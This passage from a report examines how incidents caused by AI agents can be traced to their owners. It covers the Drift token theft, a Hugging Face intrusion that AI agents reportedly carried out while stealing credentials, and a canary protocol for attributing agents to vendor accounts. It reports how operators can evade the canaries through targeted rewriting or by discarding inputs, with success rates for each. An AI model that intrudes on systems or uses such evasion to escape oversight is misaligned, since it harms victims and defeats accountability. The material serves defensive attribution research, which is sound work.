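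The 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft, a sales software company, is more directly relevant to delegated credentials. Customers had connected its chatbot, Drift, to their Salesforce databases, and each connection gave Drift an OAuth token. Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export customers' data from as early as 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use, and Google published its findings on 26 August.

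The exports appeared to Salesforce to come from an application that each customer had approved. The attackers deleted the export jobs they had created, but the logs survived. Google advised customers to search the logs for unusual queries by Drift. The revocation applied to the whole connected application, so it also disconnected customers whose data had not been stolen.

| Incident | Who noticed | From which record | How long it took | Delegated company credentials? |
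|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, seen by Hugging Face | Its own detection system | Several correlated security signals | 2 to 4 days | No |
| Hugging Face, seen by OpenAI | Its monitoring tool | Identity-related API calls | 8 days, and 1 more to make the match | Only inside OpenAI |
| Australian portal | Not stated | Not stated | Agency told after 84 days | No |
| AISI test | Its monitoring | Outbound network data | Contained within an hour | No |

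Drift is not in the table because the attackers, as far as anyone has reported, were people. Like the Vercel breach, it shows how a thief can exploit access that customers have delegated to an application. It is little evidence of how often a company's own agent misuses such access, and the other three cases don't establish that either.

### Why tracing stalls between organisations

In the harmful refund case, the company owns the agents and can trace the whole task. Tracing is much harder when somebody else's agent causes the harm. Hugging Face had detailed records of the attack but could not tell which model was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward five days later.

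*Who Owns This Agent?* points out that the victim and the model's vendor each hold only part of the evidence. Trace identifiers do not help, because an attacker has no reason to pass them on. Investigators can still connect the evidence through network logs, payment records and court orders. The paper accepts that these methods are good enough for a single incident, but each incident requires a separate investigation across several organisations. It expects agents to cause incidents faster than investigators can trace them this way.

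The Hugging Face match depended on luck, because the agents had left stolen credentials where OpenAI's responders found them, and both companies recognised the same strings. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to make such a match deliberately.

### A protocol for tracing an agent to an account

The protocol uses a canary, a distinctive marker that the investigator places in something the agent will read. When the agent passes the material to its model, the marker enters the vendor's log. Suppose that an unknown agent is flooding Maria's company with false refund claims. The tracing would have four steps:

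1. **Inject.** An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, has the company include the reference code "RF-8K2M61" in its reply to a claim.
2. **Request.** The agent reads the reply at 16:20. The authority sends the code and a short time window, such as 16:19 to 16:21, to each participating model vendor.
3. **Search.** Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window for the code.
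4. **Return.** A vendor that finds a match identifies the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or give the result to the authority for legal process.

The narrow window keeps the search small, and the authority never sees other customers' sessions. If the agent does not accept messages, the authority has to predict what the agent will read next and plant the marker there.

An exact code works if the agent's operator is not trying to hide. In tests, the vendor recovered every code that researchers put in a conversation or in a server response that reached the model unchanged. Ordinary software can remove a code before it reaches the model, for example when summarising a web page. Codes survived more often in file names and visible text than in hidden parts of a page.

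An operator who wants to avoid tracing can rewrite everything before the model sees it, which destroys exact codes. The researchers therefore use semantic canaries, which are properties of the content such as the caller's mood or the layout of a page. A single property is weak evidence because it can easily occur by chance, as when a caller is angry. The authority therefore secretly chooses k properties from a list of n and includes them all. The vendor reports a match if its classifier detects at least m of the k.

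In the conversation test, n was 30. With k = 5 and m = 3, the operator has to remove at least three of the five chosen properties to escape, without knowing which they are. An operator who reliably removed 15 of the 30 would escape half the time, and would have to remove 28 to be certain of escaping. Each removal may also damage information that the agent needs for its task.

### How well the protocol worked

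The researchers tested it on synthetic conversations, on web pages, and on an agent that solved hacking challenges. The table shows results for five properties. The threshold was three for the conversations and four for the web pages and the agent.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
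| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

For the targeted rewriting, the operator knew the full list of properties and rewrote any it found. This prevented most of the tracing in conversations, where each property appears in only a few places, but worked poorly on web pages, which repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text. Tracing with nine properties raised the share of conversations found after rewriting to 84.7%.

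Evasion made the agent less useful. Targeted rewriting cut the share of hacking challenges it solved from 39% to 17% in the run with six properties, and from 31% to 9% in the run with seven. An operator could instead discard any input that contained too many of the listed properties. At settings that gave the vendor a false-match rate of 0.2%, the operator would have discarded 84% of ordinary conversations, though the vendor also found fewer of the marked conversations (79%).

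False matches limit what a vendor can do with a result. If 10,000 conversations are active during the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces 150 false matches, and even 0.2% produces 20. The 10.6% rate for web pages would produce 1,060. The researchers intend the output as a ranked list for review, and a vendor that suspended every match would mostly suspend innocent customers. An exact code avoids this problem but is easy to remove.

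The test data also differed from a vendor's real logs because a small language model wrote the conversations. The false-match rate for the hacking challenges comes from only 150 sessions. In two of the three settings, marked examples were longer than unmarked ones, which may have helped the classifier find them.

The protocol works only if vendors keep the text of their customers' requests, link it to accounts, and answer the authority honestly. The authority may not know which vendor to ask, so any vendor that refuses to take part leaves a gap, and the protocol can't reach an operator who runs a model on private servers. *Who Owns This Agent?* also excludes cases where the vendor cooperates with the attacker. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so the protocol would have relied on it to search the logs of its own tests and report what it found.

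That intrusion had also ended before Hugging Face disclosed it, and by then it was too late to plant anything new. But any string that the agent has read can serve in place of a planted code if it is long and unusual enough to be unique within the window. Hugging Face could have asked vendors to search for the names of private files that the agents had opened, provided it had recorded which files they were and when the agents read them.
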